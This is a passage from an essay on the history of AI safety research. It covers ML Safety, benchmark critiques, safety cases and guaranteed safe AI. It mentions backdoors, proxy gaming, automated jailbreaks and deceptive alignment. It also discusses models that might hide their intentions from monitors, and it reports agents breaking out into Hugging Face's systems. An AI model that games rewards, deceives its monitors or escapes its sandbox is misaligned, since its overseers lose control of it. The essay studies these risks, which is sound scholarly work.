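The people in the table fit neither a simple story of recruitment nor a simple story of merger. Existential-risk donors paid for many of the moves between 2015 and 2017, but Russell was concerned before they paid him, Weld had asked his question 21 years earlier, and Kohli worked for a company with commercial reasons to want reliable systems. Amodei, Steinhardt and Christiano all knew people at MIRI by 2014, so for them the two subjects were already connected before the supposed merger.

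Many of the people the engineering view relies on did not make such a move in these years. Nancy Leveson, who published a handbook on STPA with John Thomas in 2018, continued to work on aircraft, medical devices and other complex systems. Lorenzo Strigini applied his methods for judging very reliable software to self-driving cars in 2019. Battista Biggio stayed in computer security, and Guy Katz stayed in formal verification. Gilmer worked alongside Brown and Olsson at Google, and by 2019 he was writing on robustness with Hendrycks, but he was still studying the errors of image classifiers. Aleksander Mądry stayed at MIT to study adversarial examples and did not take a safety post at OpenAI until 2023.

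Not every researcher who was approached moved into long-term alignment. GiveWell interviewed Tom Mitchell, who chaired the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon, nine days before it interviewed Russell, and Steinhardt was present both times (GiveWell's *A conversation with Tom Mitchell on February 19, 2014*). Mitchell was not among the 37 grant winners of 2015. In 2017, he and the economist Erik Brynjolfsson wrote in *Science* about the effects of AI on jobs.

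## ML Safety as a named research programme

Dan Hendrycks, who had written on robustness and anomaly detection with Dietterich, began collecting ideas for a new research agenda around 2016. He published it in 2021 as *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*, with Nicholas Carlini, who came from computer security, and John Schulman and Jacob Steinhardt, who had helped write *Concrete Problems*. The paper defined ML Safety as machine learning research that aims to make the adoption of machine learning more beneficial, "with emphasis on long-term and long-tail risks". Long-tail risks come from rare events that can do great damage.

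### Robustness, monitoring, alignment and systemic safety

Robustness means withstanding hazards. A self-driving car has to recognise a stop sign that is tilted or half hidden, but ignore one on a shirt or one held upside down by a traffic officer. Each case is rare, and nobody can list them all. Researchers can measure this kind of robustness by a model's accuracy on unusual scenes, real or simulated, preferably scenes on which ordinary models do much worse.

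Monitoring means identifying hazards. For example, an attacker may have put a backdoor into the face recognition system that controls entry to a building, so that it admits anyone who wears a particular piece of jewellery but still passes every ordinary test. To evaluate a detector, researchers can plant backdoors in some models and count how many it finds. Monitoring also includes looking for abilities that nobody intended. Larger versions of the language model GPT-3 learned some arithmetic, although its developers had not set out to teach it any.

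Alignment means giving systems good objectives and getting them to pursue those objectives safely. In one boat-racing game, an agent got a high score by going the wrong way, catching fire and hitting other boats, without finishing the race. Hendrycks's talk *Surveying Safety Research Directions* (2023) described a way to measure this problem, taken from work by Schulman and others. Researchers train a reward model on people's judgments and treat it as the true standard. They use its outputs to train a second reward model, the proxy, and then train an agent to score well on the proxy. If the agent's score rises on the proxy but falls on the standard, the agent is exploiting the proxy's mistakes.

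Systemic safety, which Hendrycks and his co-authors also called external safety, uses machine learning to reduce dangers around AI systems, such as cyberattacks and rash decisions by governments. One proposal is a program that forecasts political crises. Researchers could test it by giving it only the data available before a historical event and checking the probability it assigns to what happened next.

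### What changed between 2016 and 2021

The table compares the two agendas. The match is approximate, because Hendrycks and colleagues did not go through the 2016 problems one by one.

| Problem in 2016 | Nearest place in 2021 |
|---|---|
| Side effects | Alignment, under unintended consequences |
| Reward hacking | Alignment, under "proxy gaming" |
| Scalable oversight | No heading of its own; parts appear under honesty and learning human values |
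| Safe exploration | No heading of its own; a few lines on constraints and caution |
| Distribution shift | Robustness to rare events, anomaly detection and calibration |
| Security, as a related problem | Robustness, as one of its two main topics |
| Little or no discussion | Backdoors, unexpected abilities, AI that does moral philosophy, cyberdefence, forecasting |

Attackers, a minor concern in the 2016 agenda, became a central one in the new agenda. Safe exploration, arguably the most studied of the 2016 problems, nearly disappeared. One likely reason is that Hendrycks wanted to reach the many researchers who work on text or images and never use reinforcement learning.

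The new agenda also drew on safety engineering, which *Concrete Problems* hardly did. Hendrycks and colleagues argue for starting safety work early, citing a 1984 report on aircraft acquisition for the estimate that engineers make about 75 percent of the decisions most critical to safety early in development. They use the 737 MAX crashes to show how competition can make a company less cautious. But they warn against relying on older engineering methods. Methods for making electromechanical hardware safe did not carry over to the new problems of software, and they expect software methods to fail in the same way for machine learning. They took most of their techniques from outside safety engineering.

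### Hazard analysis for existential risk

Nine months later, Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022), in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, went further. They complained that writing on existential risk from AI relied on a rudimentary kind of hazard analysis, and they introduced its readers to the established kind. They begin with an equation:

Risk = Hazard × Exposure × Vulnerability

A chemical company can reduce the risk from a leak by using less dangerous chemicals (lower hazard), building the plant far from any town (lower exposure) or giving its workers protective clothing (lower vulnerability). In AI, alignment makes the system less hazardous, monitoring reduces exposure and robustness reduces vulnerability. Systemic safety can affect all three.

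Hendrycks and Mazeika say that the multiplication signs only indicate that the factors interact, so nobody should put numbers into the equation. They also divide by the ability to cope with an accident. For an existential catastrophe this ability is zero by definition, so they conclude that the risk is limitless. This reflects the permanence of extinction, but it doesn't help in choosing between two projects that both address a limitless risk.

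Their measure of reliability is more useful for comparisons. If a system works with probability *p*, it has

k = −log₁₀(1 − p)

Reliability can be measured in "nines", so 99 percent is two nines and 99.9 percent is three. If the yearly chance of avoiding catastrophe is 99 percent, the average wait for a catastrophe is about 100 years. At 99.9 percent, it is about 1,000 years. Hendrycks and Mazeika see no acceptable rate of failure for existential risk, because even one failure is too many.

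They cite Leveson repeatedly and adopt her system view of safety. When Dobbe complained that year that AI researchers had yet to absorb this view, these two had already started to, though they used it to organise research on existential risk. They infer from it that a researcher need not show how a project would directly prevent an accident. A project may help indirectly, for example by making safety features cheaper or improving safety culture.

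This is reasonable, but almost any project can claim an indirect benefit, so Hendrycks and Mazeika add a test of whether the work improves safety more than it improves general capability. Suppose that among ordinary image classifiers, each extra point of accuracy comes with half a point on a test of anomaly detection. One team trains on ten times more data and gains 6 points of accuracy and 3 points of detection. Its model is safer by this measure, but no safer than an ordinary classifier with the same accuracy. Another team gains 3 points of detection with no change in accuracy, so only this team has improved the balance between safety and capability.

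They apply their questions to five earlier papers, including the one on adversarial training by Mądry's group. As *Concrete Problems* does, they compare a system pursuing a learned objective to an attacker looking for errors, and they argue that training against the worst case could make such errors harder to exploit. The method easily passes the balance test because it makes image classifiers more robust but less accurate on ordinary pictures. They mark it as vulnerable to competitive pressure because a company may not want to give up accuracy for robustness. They also admit that the rules that limit attacks on images to small changes may be irrelevant to learned objectives.

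This is a good argument for studying adversarial training, but it is evidence about researchers' reasons in 2022 and does not explain why Mądry's group did the work in 2017.

### Hendrycks's strategy

Soon after the 2021 agenda appeared, Hendrycks explained it in the *Alignment Newsletter*, a digest for people interested in alignment. He wanted more than a third of machine learning researchers to work on safety, and he thought philosophical arguments about alignment would never recruit that many. He planned instead to "try winning them over with interesting problems" and to make safety work prestigious.

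Hendrycks also explained that the agenda avoided the term "AGI" because it would put off most academics. The agenda left existential risk implicit, hinted at it or used the phrase "permanent catastrophe". He then told the newsletter's readers how each problem related to existential risk. For instance, he compared backdoors to a "treacherous turn", in which a machine behaves well until people can no longer stop it.

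On the single-origin view, this is the best evidence yet for Krueger's account. Hendrycks was describing his own motives within months, whereas Krueger was recalling other people's long afterwards. Hendrycks said outright that he had chosen problems and words to bring people into work he valued for its bearing on existential risk. He also said that he and his co-authors used systems theory to introduce the idea that a trained model might pursue its own goals, because they expected this to be more convincing. So at least some of the agenda's engineering language was meant to persuade.

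On the merger view, the important fact is that the problems already interested people who did not share Hendrycks's motive. He told the alignment community to stop "textbook territorialism" and to welcome able researchers who did not post on its forums or belong to effective altruism. He expected their many small improvements to matter more than anything a few researchers with "the purest intentions" could achieve. Carlini, who had studied attacks on machine learning for security reasons, could sign the agenda without changing his subject.

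I think the statement supports the single-origin view of why Hendrycks chose these problems, and the merger view of where many of them came from. It isn't conclusive about his motives, because he was writing for readers who might have dismissed an agenda that never mentioned extinction. The motive was also visible in his published work. The agenda's appendix ranks problems by whether solving them would reduce the risk of permanent catastrophe, and a year later Hendrycks used "X-Risk" in a title.

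In his 2023 talk, Hendrycks said that some people had switched from "safety" to "alignment" because "safety" had come to mean only self-driving cars. He said that "alignment" was then watered down too, until it often meant "business alignment", or making a model do what customers want.

### The Center for AI Safety

In 2022 Hendrycks and Oliver Zhang founded the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit that put much of the strategy into practice. It offered an online course called "Intro to ML Safety", gave safety researchers access to a computing cluster and ran a fellowship for philosophers. At NeurIPS in 2022, the organisers of an ML Safety workshop offered prizes for the best papers. They offered separate prizes for explaining how a paper related to catastrophic or existential risk, so researchers who came for the technical problems also had a financial reason to consider those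 risks.

The centre soon became much more open about its motive. In May 2023 it published a one-sentence statement saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, and hundreds of professors and the heads of leading AI companies signed it. Two months later, researchers at Carnegie Mellon and the centre published an automated method for jailbreaking chatbots. The centre's political arm sponsored a California bill on the safety of large AI models, which the governor vetoed in 2024.

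By 2025 the centre's work had spread well beyond the 2021 agenda. In January the centre and the company Scale AI released Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult academic questions. It measures general capability, which Hendrycks had told safety researchers not to advance. Measuring capability does not directly advance it, and governments need to know what models can do, but a well-known test also gives developers a target. In March Hendrycks co-wrote a strategy paper on how states might deter one another from racing to build superintelligence. He was still directing the centre in 2026.

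### Will present work carry over?

The agenda is based on the assumption that solving problems in current systems will help with much more powerful ones. In 2018 a researcher who had just attended an Open Philanthropy workshop on AI safety questioned this with a historical example. In the 1890s New York had more than a hundred thousand working horses, and their manure was a serious threat to public health. A sensible planner would have looked for better ways to remove it. Then cars replaced the horses, and the problem disappeared along with most of the work on solving it.

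Safety research could fail in the same way if AI stops relying on reinforcement learning, gradients or a separate training stage. Even a problem that remains may need a new solution. For example, cars can run people over just as horses did, but better reins would not make cars safer. The objection is more serious for methods than for philosophical questions, which the researcher accepted might outlast any technology.

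Hendrycks and Mazeika, analysing a method for finding backdoors, claim only "at least some chance" that such work will transfer, partly because deep learning seems likely to last. They also think the method could survive changes within deep learning. This answers a smaller worry than the one about horses, in which the technology itself is replaced. Their better reply is that research also leaves behind trained people, standards and habits of caution. Similarly, a city whose public health officials had experience with manure was better prepared for exhaust fumes.

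Events since 2018 have partly supported them. Developers still train leading models with gradients, and reinforcement learning has become more important. But the change from image classifiers to language models was disruptive. Hendrycks said he needed about a year after GPT-3 to reorient himself, and that an agenda written in 2020 would have been far more confused. Gradient-based attacks carried over from images to text, but adversarial training carried over much less well.

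### Do safety benchmarks measure safety?

The other objection comes from Hendrycks's own centre. In *Safetywashing* (2024), Ren, Basart and colleagues asked whether tests meant to measure safety mostly measure general capability. If they do, a company can train a larger model and advertise its higher score as progress on safety, the practice the title refers to.

They gave 26 chat models twelve tests of general ability, such as mathematics and common-sense reasoning, and put the scores on a common scale. They then used principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of the scores that varies most from model to model. This sum captured about 71 percent of the variation, and it served as each model's capability score. Finally, they compared the models' order on capability with their order on each safety test, using Spearman's rank correlation. With *n* models and no ties, this is

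1 − 6 × (sum of squared differences in rank) / (n(n² − 1))

Suppose five models rank 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 on capability and 2, 1, 3, 5, 4 on safety. The squared differences add up to 4, so the correlation is 1 − 24/120 = 0.8. The two tests put the models in nearly the same order.

The table gives some of the results. A higher safety score always means a safer model, so a negative number means that more capable models tend to score worse on safety.

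| Safety test | What it is meant to measure | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Long reading tasks, used to study oversight | 0.89 |
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral considerations | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people prefer | 0.79 |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating groups equally in decisions | 0.33 |
| GCG | Resisting automated jailbreaks | −0.28 |
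| Sycophancy | Not just repeating the user's opinion | −0.67 |
| WMDP, biology | Lacking knowledge useful for weapons | −0.88 |

The tests of general ability correlated with one another at 0.675 on average, so the top four safety tests correlate with capability at least as strongly as those tests do with each other. Ren and colleagues counted any correlation below 0.4 as low, and concluded that around half of the safety tests were mostly tracking capability.

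The choice of measure can decide the result, as it does for calibration. Suppose one model is always 60 percent confident and right 60 percent of the time, and another is always 90 percent confident and right 90 percent of the time. Both are perfectly calibrated. But the Brier score, a common measure of error in probabilities, adds a term to the calibration error:

calibration error + average of c(1 − c)

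where *c* is the proportion of right answers at each level of confidence. The first model scores 0 + 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24 and the second 0 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. Lower is better, so the second looks much better calibrated when it is only more accurate. Across chat models, the Brier score had a correlation of 0.955 with accuracy. A measure of calibration error alone had a correlation of 0.20.

A defender of the criticised tests can reply that researchers often use them to compare methods on one fixed model, where differences in general capability matter much less. Oversight researchers, for example, use hard questions to see whether a weak supervisor can get true answers from a stronger system. Ren and colleagues accept that keeping the model fixed can help, but say a rule to do so is weak once a test becomes popular. They point out that Google DeepMind reported one bias test as a safety measure,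 although its creators had included it only for comparison.

The study has other limits. A problem can be real even if a high correlation suggests that larger models may solve it without special effort, and a low correlation does not make a test good. Many of the 26 models belong to the same few families, so they provide less evidence than 26 unrelated models would. Ren and colleagues also left out anomaly detection, backdoors and transparency because they lacked well-established tests, so the study omits much of the monitoring part of the 2021 agenda.

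Most of the group worked at the Center for AI Safety, so the study is not an independent check on Hendrycks's ideas. But its results were unfavourable to two benchmarks he had helped create. ETHICS did badly, and scores on ImageNet-A, a set of difficult photographs, had a correlation of 0.98 with ordinary accuracy.

"Safetywashing" goes too far when it concludes that alignment theory is a "counterproductive paradigm" for safety research. It shows that popular tests of human preferences are poor tests of safety, but many alignment theorists would agree, since they have long worried that a machine could learn to please people without sharing their goals.

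In 2025 Ren, Mazeika and others followed up with MASK, a test designed to separate honesty from accuracy. It first uses a neutral question to establish what a model believes, then pressures the model to say something else. Larger models were more accurate but not more honest. This supports the claim that honesty and accuracy are separate properties, though again most of the evidence comes from the people who made the claim.

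## Whether the streams merged after 2016

If reliability researchers and people worried about superintelligence had merged their work around 2016, they should have shared conferences, co-authors and methods soon afterwards. They did share some of these, but often years later.

### Two communities in 2020

In a blog post for the University of York, *A tale of two research communities* (2020), Francis Rhys Ward wrote that two groups used the term "AI safety" and meant different things by it. That August, he had just left the university's Assuring Autonomy International Programme, a centre for the safety of autonomous systems, and was about to start a doctorate in London on how machines can learn human values.

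The assurance group sets safety requirements for a particular system and collects evidence that it meets them. Its guidance covers, for example, how to apply STPA to a robot that works beside people. The other group, which Ward called longtermist, studied the goals of machines more capable than people, often with decision theory and game theory. Ward wrote his post to introduce the two groups so that they could learn from each other, which would have been unnecessary if they had merged four years earlier. This is one person's impression, but few people knew both groups as well as he did, and he mentioned a similar appeal by Aryeh Englander at Johns Hopkins.

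The groups also had separate places to publish. SAFECOMP, a conference on computer safety that began in 1979, added a workshop on AI safety engineering in 2018. The Alignment Forum, a website where alignment researchers post results and debate them in the comments, opened the same year. Researchers who want quick criticism of an idea about superintelligence can get it there without waiting for SAFECOMP, but an engineer whose university counts refereed papers has little reason to post on the forum. The SafeAI workshop, first held at the AAAI conference in 2019, was more mixed. Its organisers included Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of CSER, the Cambridge centre on existential risk, and Xiaowei Huang, who works on verifying neural networks.

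### Why some researchers wanted a separate term

Two months before Ward's post, Critch and Krueger's *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) had separated "existential safety", the prevention of human extinction, from the safety of present-day AI. Krueger later wrote that people had broadened "AI safety" to make work on existential risk respectable.

They made the distinction because the AI systems of 2020 were too limited to threaten humanity, so making one of them safe did not in itself reduce the risk of extinction. They also reasoned that some safety methods might carry over to more capable systems, but others might stop working and leave people with false confidence. For example, requiring an inspector to approve every route that delivery drones propose works as long as he can recognise a bad one. If he later has to approve a machine's plans for a national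 power grid, he may sign plans he cannot follow, and his signature will make them look safer than they are.

Their other reason was that some problems people don't usually call safety problems could endanger everyone if they arose with far more powerful systems. One is unaccountable control, which injures nobody when the system only sorts job applications. Existential safety therefore overlaps with both ordinary safety and AI ethics but isn't part of either.

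The distinction does not require separate research. Critch and Krueger listed 29 research directions, including formal verification and better-calibrated confidence, and expected people to pursue many of them for unrelated reasons. They ordered the list by the number of people and AI systems involved, because a method that lets one person direct one system may not help when many companies' systems interact.

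Critch and Krueger also wrote that they knew of no technical agenda that discussed existential risk from AI at length. One explanation they offered, citing *Concrete Problems*, was that most relevant work also applies to smaller problems, which researchers use as concrete examples. This is a more innocent account of the cleaning robot than the one Krueger gave in 2026, and he gave it closer to the paper's publication. But they also thought that science fiction had put academics off the subject, which would have given researchers a reason to avoid mentioning extinction.

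### What co-authorship can measure

*Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) measures a divide in the literature between AI safety and AI ethics, the study of matters such as bias, fairness and accountability. It does not compare reliability with alignment.

The study started with 102,329 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025. A search for 114 safety terms and 102 ethics terms reduced these to 11,831, and a language model then removed papers that were mainly about something else, which left 6,442. The study labelled a paper pure safety if it matched only safety terms, pure ethics if it matched only ethics terms, and mixed if it matched both, as 9.5 percent did. It labelled authors in the same way from all their papers and kept the 4,564 authors who had at least two.

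Their main result is that 83.1 percent of collaborations stayed within one group. For safety researchers alone the figure was 73.5 percent, and for ethics researchers 68.2 percent. It may seem odd that the overall figure is higher than both, but the arithmetic works if the count includes only pure authors. For every 100 collaborations between two safety researchers, there would be about 77 between two ethics researchers and 36 across the divide:

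100 / (100 + 36) ≈ 73.5%

77 / (77 + 36) ≈ 68%

(100 + 77) / (100 + 77 + 36) ≈ 83.1%

The corresponding figures for papers fit the same formula, so the result seems to exclude every collaboration with a mixed author, and mixed authors make up 51 percent of the network. The result shows that specialists mostly work with others on their own side, but not that four-fifths of all collaboration stays on one side.

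Some of the other results are also weaker than they look. The best-connected 1 percent of authors lay on 58 percent of the shortest paths between the two groups, which Roytburg and Miller took as a sign of fragile contact. When they shuffled the labels at random, the figure was still 52.9 percent, so most of the concentration comes from a few very well-connected authors in the network. They also found that chains of at most five collaborations connected 16.9 percent of pairs with one author from each group, fewer than the 21.5 percent they expected by chance. But such chains connected only 15.0 percent of pairs of ethics researchers, so by this measure ethics researchers are further from each other than from safety researchers.

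None of this can test the merger view, because Roytburg and Miller count both streams as safety research. Their safety terms include "distributional shift" and "formal verification" as well as "existential risk" and "instrumental goals". They trace AI safety to Bostrom and Yudkowsky, but a paper on image classifiers in fog could count as pure safety regardless of whether its authors had read either. Their sample also omits SAFECOMP and the Alignment Forum. A useful test would separate the two streams within the safety group, add the missing venues, and examine citations as well as co-authorship.

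### Safety cases for frontier models

Since 2024, the most visible borrowing from engineering has been the safety case. In October 2024, Marie Buhl and colleagues proposed in *Safety cases for frontier AI* that companies building the most capable models should be able to explain why each is safe enough to develop or deploy. Joshua Clymer and others had published a framework for such arguments a few months earlier. The UK's AI Security Institute made safety cases a research programme and published templates.

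One template sets out an "inability" argument about cyberattacks. The developer lists ways the model could help an attacker, chooses test tasks to represent each one, and shows that the model fails the tasks. Splitting a broad claim into smaller ones is a practice from engineering. But the argument depends almost entirely on tests of the finished model, and it no longer holds once a new model passes them.

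Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, object to this reliance on tests. All three work at York, and Ibrahim Habli also co-wrote the complaint that the meaning of "safety" had gradually broadened. They point out that a jet engine is safe because its designers made careful decisions for years, and that final tests, such as firing birds into the engine, are only one step. A safety case should therefore begin with the design and continue until the system is retired, whereas most AI safety cases concern the moment of release.

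Feakins and colleagues also noticed a flaw in how people justify using safety cases for AI. Clymer's and Buhl's groups both recommend them partly because aviation and nuclear power use them, but that record is no longer evidence for the AI version if it drops the practices that made safety cases work there. Feakins and colleagues found one template in which a claim that a system posed no risk of new kinds of cyberattack rested directly on evidence, with no argument to connect them. They found another paper that recommended "risk cases", which argue that a system is dangerous, as a companion to safety cases. The inventors of risk cases had meant them as a replacement for safety cases, and British defence authorities had already considered and rejected them.

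Feakins and colleagues showed what they wanted instead by drawing a safety argument in the notation that Kurd and Kelly had used. It covers two hazardous events. One is a model helping someone make a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. The other is deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well in training while pursuing some other goal. For each, they looked for controls during development, at release and afterwards. This is good evidence of convergence, because safety engineers took up a worry from the existential-risk literature and treated it as a hazard like any other.

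Feakins and colleagues have more trouble with the size of the harm. They accept that the severity of extinction would appear to be infinite, and Hendrycks and Mazeika had already called the risk limitless. Feakins and colleagues suggest the British rule that a risk must be "as low as reasonably practicable", which lets a company stop adding precautions once the cost is grossly disproportionate to the benefit. But if the harm is infinite, even a slight reduction in its likelihood justifies any finite cost, so the company could never stop adding precautions under this rule.

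Some alignment researchers doubt that companies should write safety cases. Ryan Greenblatt has argued that safety cases encourage bad reasoning and that developers should focus on collecting evidence. Feakins and colleagues reply that engineers have long complained of "paper safety", as in the safety case for the Nimrod aircraft, and that a proper safety case is a way of collecting evidence throughout development.

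### OpenAI's guidelines

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Two months later OpenAI published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which proposed requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any reinforcement learning run on a frontier model. The paper called safety cases an "aspirational north star" and conceded that making them as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear reactors would be hard, because each more capable model can behave in unexpectedly complex ways.

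Many of the details would be familiar to a safety engineer, because OpenAI proposed to investigate misalignment much as an airline investigates a crash. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, OpenAI recommended keeping tamper-proof records of what agents do, so that investigators can rely on them after an incident, and building an alert system that could pause a run automatically. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, lists other elements, including written dissents before a run starts and a search for the root cause of every misalignment incident.

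The guidelines partly answered the complaint from York, because they covered training. But as The Indian Express pointed out, they did not cover deployment inside or outside the company. The research lead, the head of safety and the chief scientist had to approve a training run, but all three were employees, whereas a nuclear operator also has to satisfy a regulator.

By November the process covered more stages of a model's development and use. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), OpenAI reported that it had introduced safety cases and required a model to pass a safety review before moving from research to internal use, and again before release. It also described several layers of protection, so that if one fails, another may prevent harm. Nuclear engineers call this defence in depth. But the layers may fail together, like the wing-angle model and its separate sensor. For example, a model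 that hides its intentions from alignment tests might also hide them from the monitors that read its reasoning.

On 16 November OpenAI also signed agreements with four outside organisations, Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, to assess its models and safeguards, work it said would complement its safety cases. Apollo will test four claims, including that training did not reward models for undermining their developers and that monitors could detect the reasoning behind any attempt to do so. These claims could easily serve as goals in a safety case. But all four organisations specialise in testing or interpreting AI models, and none is an established assessor of aircraft or reactors. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of organisations but argued that their access fell short of the September pledge by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive,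 to match Anthropic's offer of employee-level access.

OpenAI was further along than some of the industry. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has said that some developers have "begun exploring" documentation inspired by safety cases.

### Guaranteed safe AI

In May 2024 David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and 15 others published *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, a more ambitious proposal that borrows from formal verification. Its author list is some of the best evidence that the streams merged. It includes Stephen Omohundro, who had argued that almost any goal gives a machine reason to protect itself; Christian Szegedy, who helped discover adversarial images; and Clark Barrett, who helped develop Reluplex. It also includes Stuart Russell and Max Tegmark, who helped write the 2015 agenda.

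They proposed to combine three things: a world model *W* that predicts what an action will do, a specification ψ of what must not happen, and a verifier that produces a proof other people can check. The proof would establish something like

P(the system violates ψ, if the world behaves as W predicts) ≤ ε

For a delivery drone, *W* would describe the wind and the battery, ψ might require the drone to stay at least ten metres from people, and ε might be one in a million. Nobody would need to understand the drone's neural network if the proof covered every action the drone could take.

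This applies the central idea of verification to machines that might be more capable than their makers. Someone still has to write the right specification, which is the difficulty Russell, Dewey and Tegmark illustrated with their robot vacuum cleaner.

Later in 2024 Yoshua Bengio and colleagues studied the case where nobody knows which world model is right. Suppose a drone flight has a 0.1 percent chance of crashing under a theory with 90 percent probability, and a 20 percent chance under a theory with 10 percent probability. The average risk is about 2.1 percent. A cautious guardrail would use the worst theory that is still plausible and block the flight. They proved limits on the true risk for guardrails of this kind, assuming, among other things, that the theories considered include the true one. They left open how to compute such limits for a practical system. The British government's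 research agency ARIA committed £59 million to a related programme under Dalrymple.

Engineers may be less enthusiastic about this borrowing than others are. Feakins and colleagues expect formal methods to be hard to apply to general-purpose neural networks, since people have long doubted that these methods are practical even for more modest software.

### The International AI Safety Report

The 2026 edition of the International AI Safety Report, which Bengio chairs and many governments support, discusses unreliable systems and loss of human control together, as two kinds of malfunction. It also recommends defence in depth, in which developers combine several safeguards. But the report covers only general-purpose AI, so an engineer certifying a neural network in a flight controller would find little in it about that task.

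The contributors to the 2025 edition included Russell, Dietterich and John McDermid, a safety engineer at York. But according to Feakins and colleagues, it took its definition of a safety case from Clymer's and Buhl's groups, not directly from the engineers who had developed the method. The method therefore reached governments through AI researchers.

### Khlaaf's objection

Heidy Khlaaf, a safety engineer who had worked on assurance for nuclear plants, thinks that AI developers have adopted safety engineers' terms but not their standards. She made the case in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026), which the security company Trail of Bits first issued in 2023. Developers often treat a system as safe if it does what people intend. To a safety engineer, these are separate questions, because a system can do exactly what its user intends and still injure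 someone else.

She also argued that nobody can assess a system's risk without saying where and how people will use it. Makers of self-driving cars specify an operational design domain, such as dry motorways in daylight at up to 100 kilometres per hour. They can then list what might go wrong there and decide what the car must do if it starts to rain. A chatbot that answers any question has no such domain, so a claim that it is "safe" has no definite meaning.

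Other writers on assurance set similar conditions. In *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025), which builds on the US defence department's AI principles, the main claim to establish is that a system will do its job without unacceptable risk within a defined scope of operation. *Not All Anquan Is the Same* (2026), a proposal about Chinese terminology, asks anyone offering assurance to state the claim, the system boundary, the class of risk and the evidence. By contrast, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* cites ISO 42001, which tells an organisation how to manage AI but sets no maximum rate for dangerous failures.

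In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, Khlaaf and Sarah Myers West went further and accused AI companies and some AI safety organisations of "safety revisionism". They argued that vague new terms let companies replace established limits on risk with weaker ones of their own, and that this is especially dangerous in military systems.

Khlaaf has shown that some of the older methods can work on language models. In 2022 she, Joshua Achiam and three others published a hazard analysis for models that write code. Khlaaf is a safety engineer, and Achiam had worked on safe exploration, developing Constrained Policy Optimization, so people from the two fields were working together by then at the latest.

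In its caveat about aviation and nuclear power, OpenAI concedes part of Khlaaf's point by admitting that its safety cases do not yet meet the standard their name implies. A developer could add that requiring a strictly defined domain would rule out general-purpose models. Khlaaf might accept that consequence, at least for weapons and power stations.

Mowshowitz's worry is different and would remain even if companies met every engineering standard. He approved of OpenAI's list of precautions, but in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* he doubted that completing it would make a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system. He also distrusted the habit of enumerating risks. Fault trees can already miss failures that nobody listed, and this weakness would be much worse with a machine that can find a route its designers did not foresee.

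Training may be the easiest place to meet Khlaaf's demand, because a developer can specify a sandbox much more precisely than the uses of a released chatbot. OpenAI now thinks frontier training should have no live internet access, but it also learned from the Hugging Face incident not to rely on sandboxing alone. A safety case for training would therefore have to treat escape from the sandbox as a hazard.
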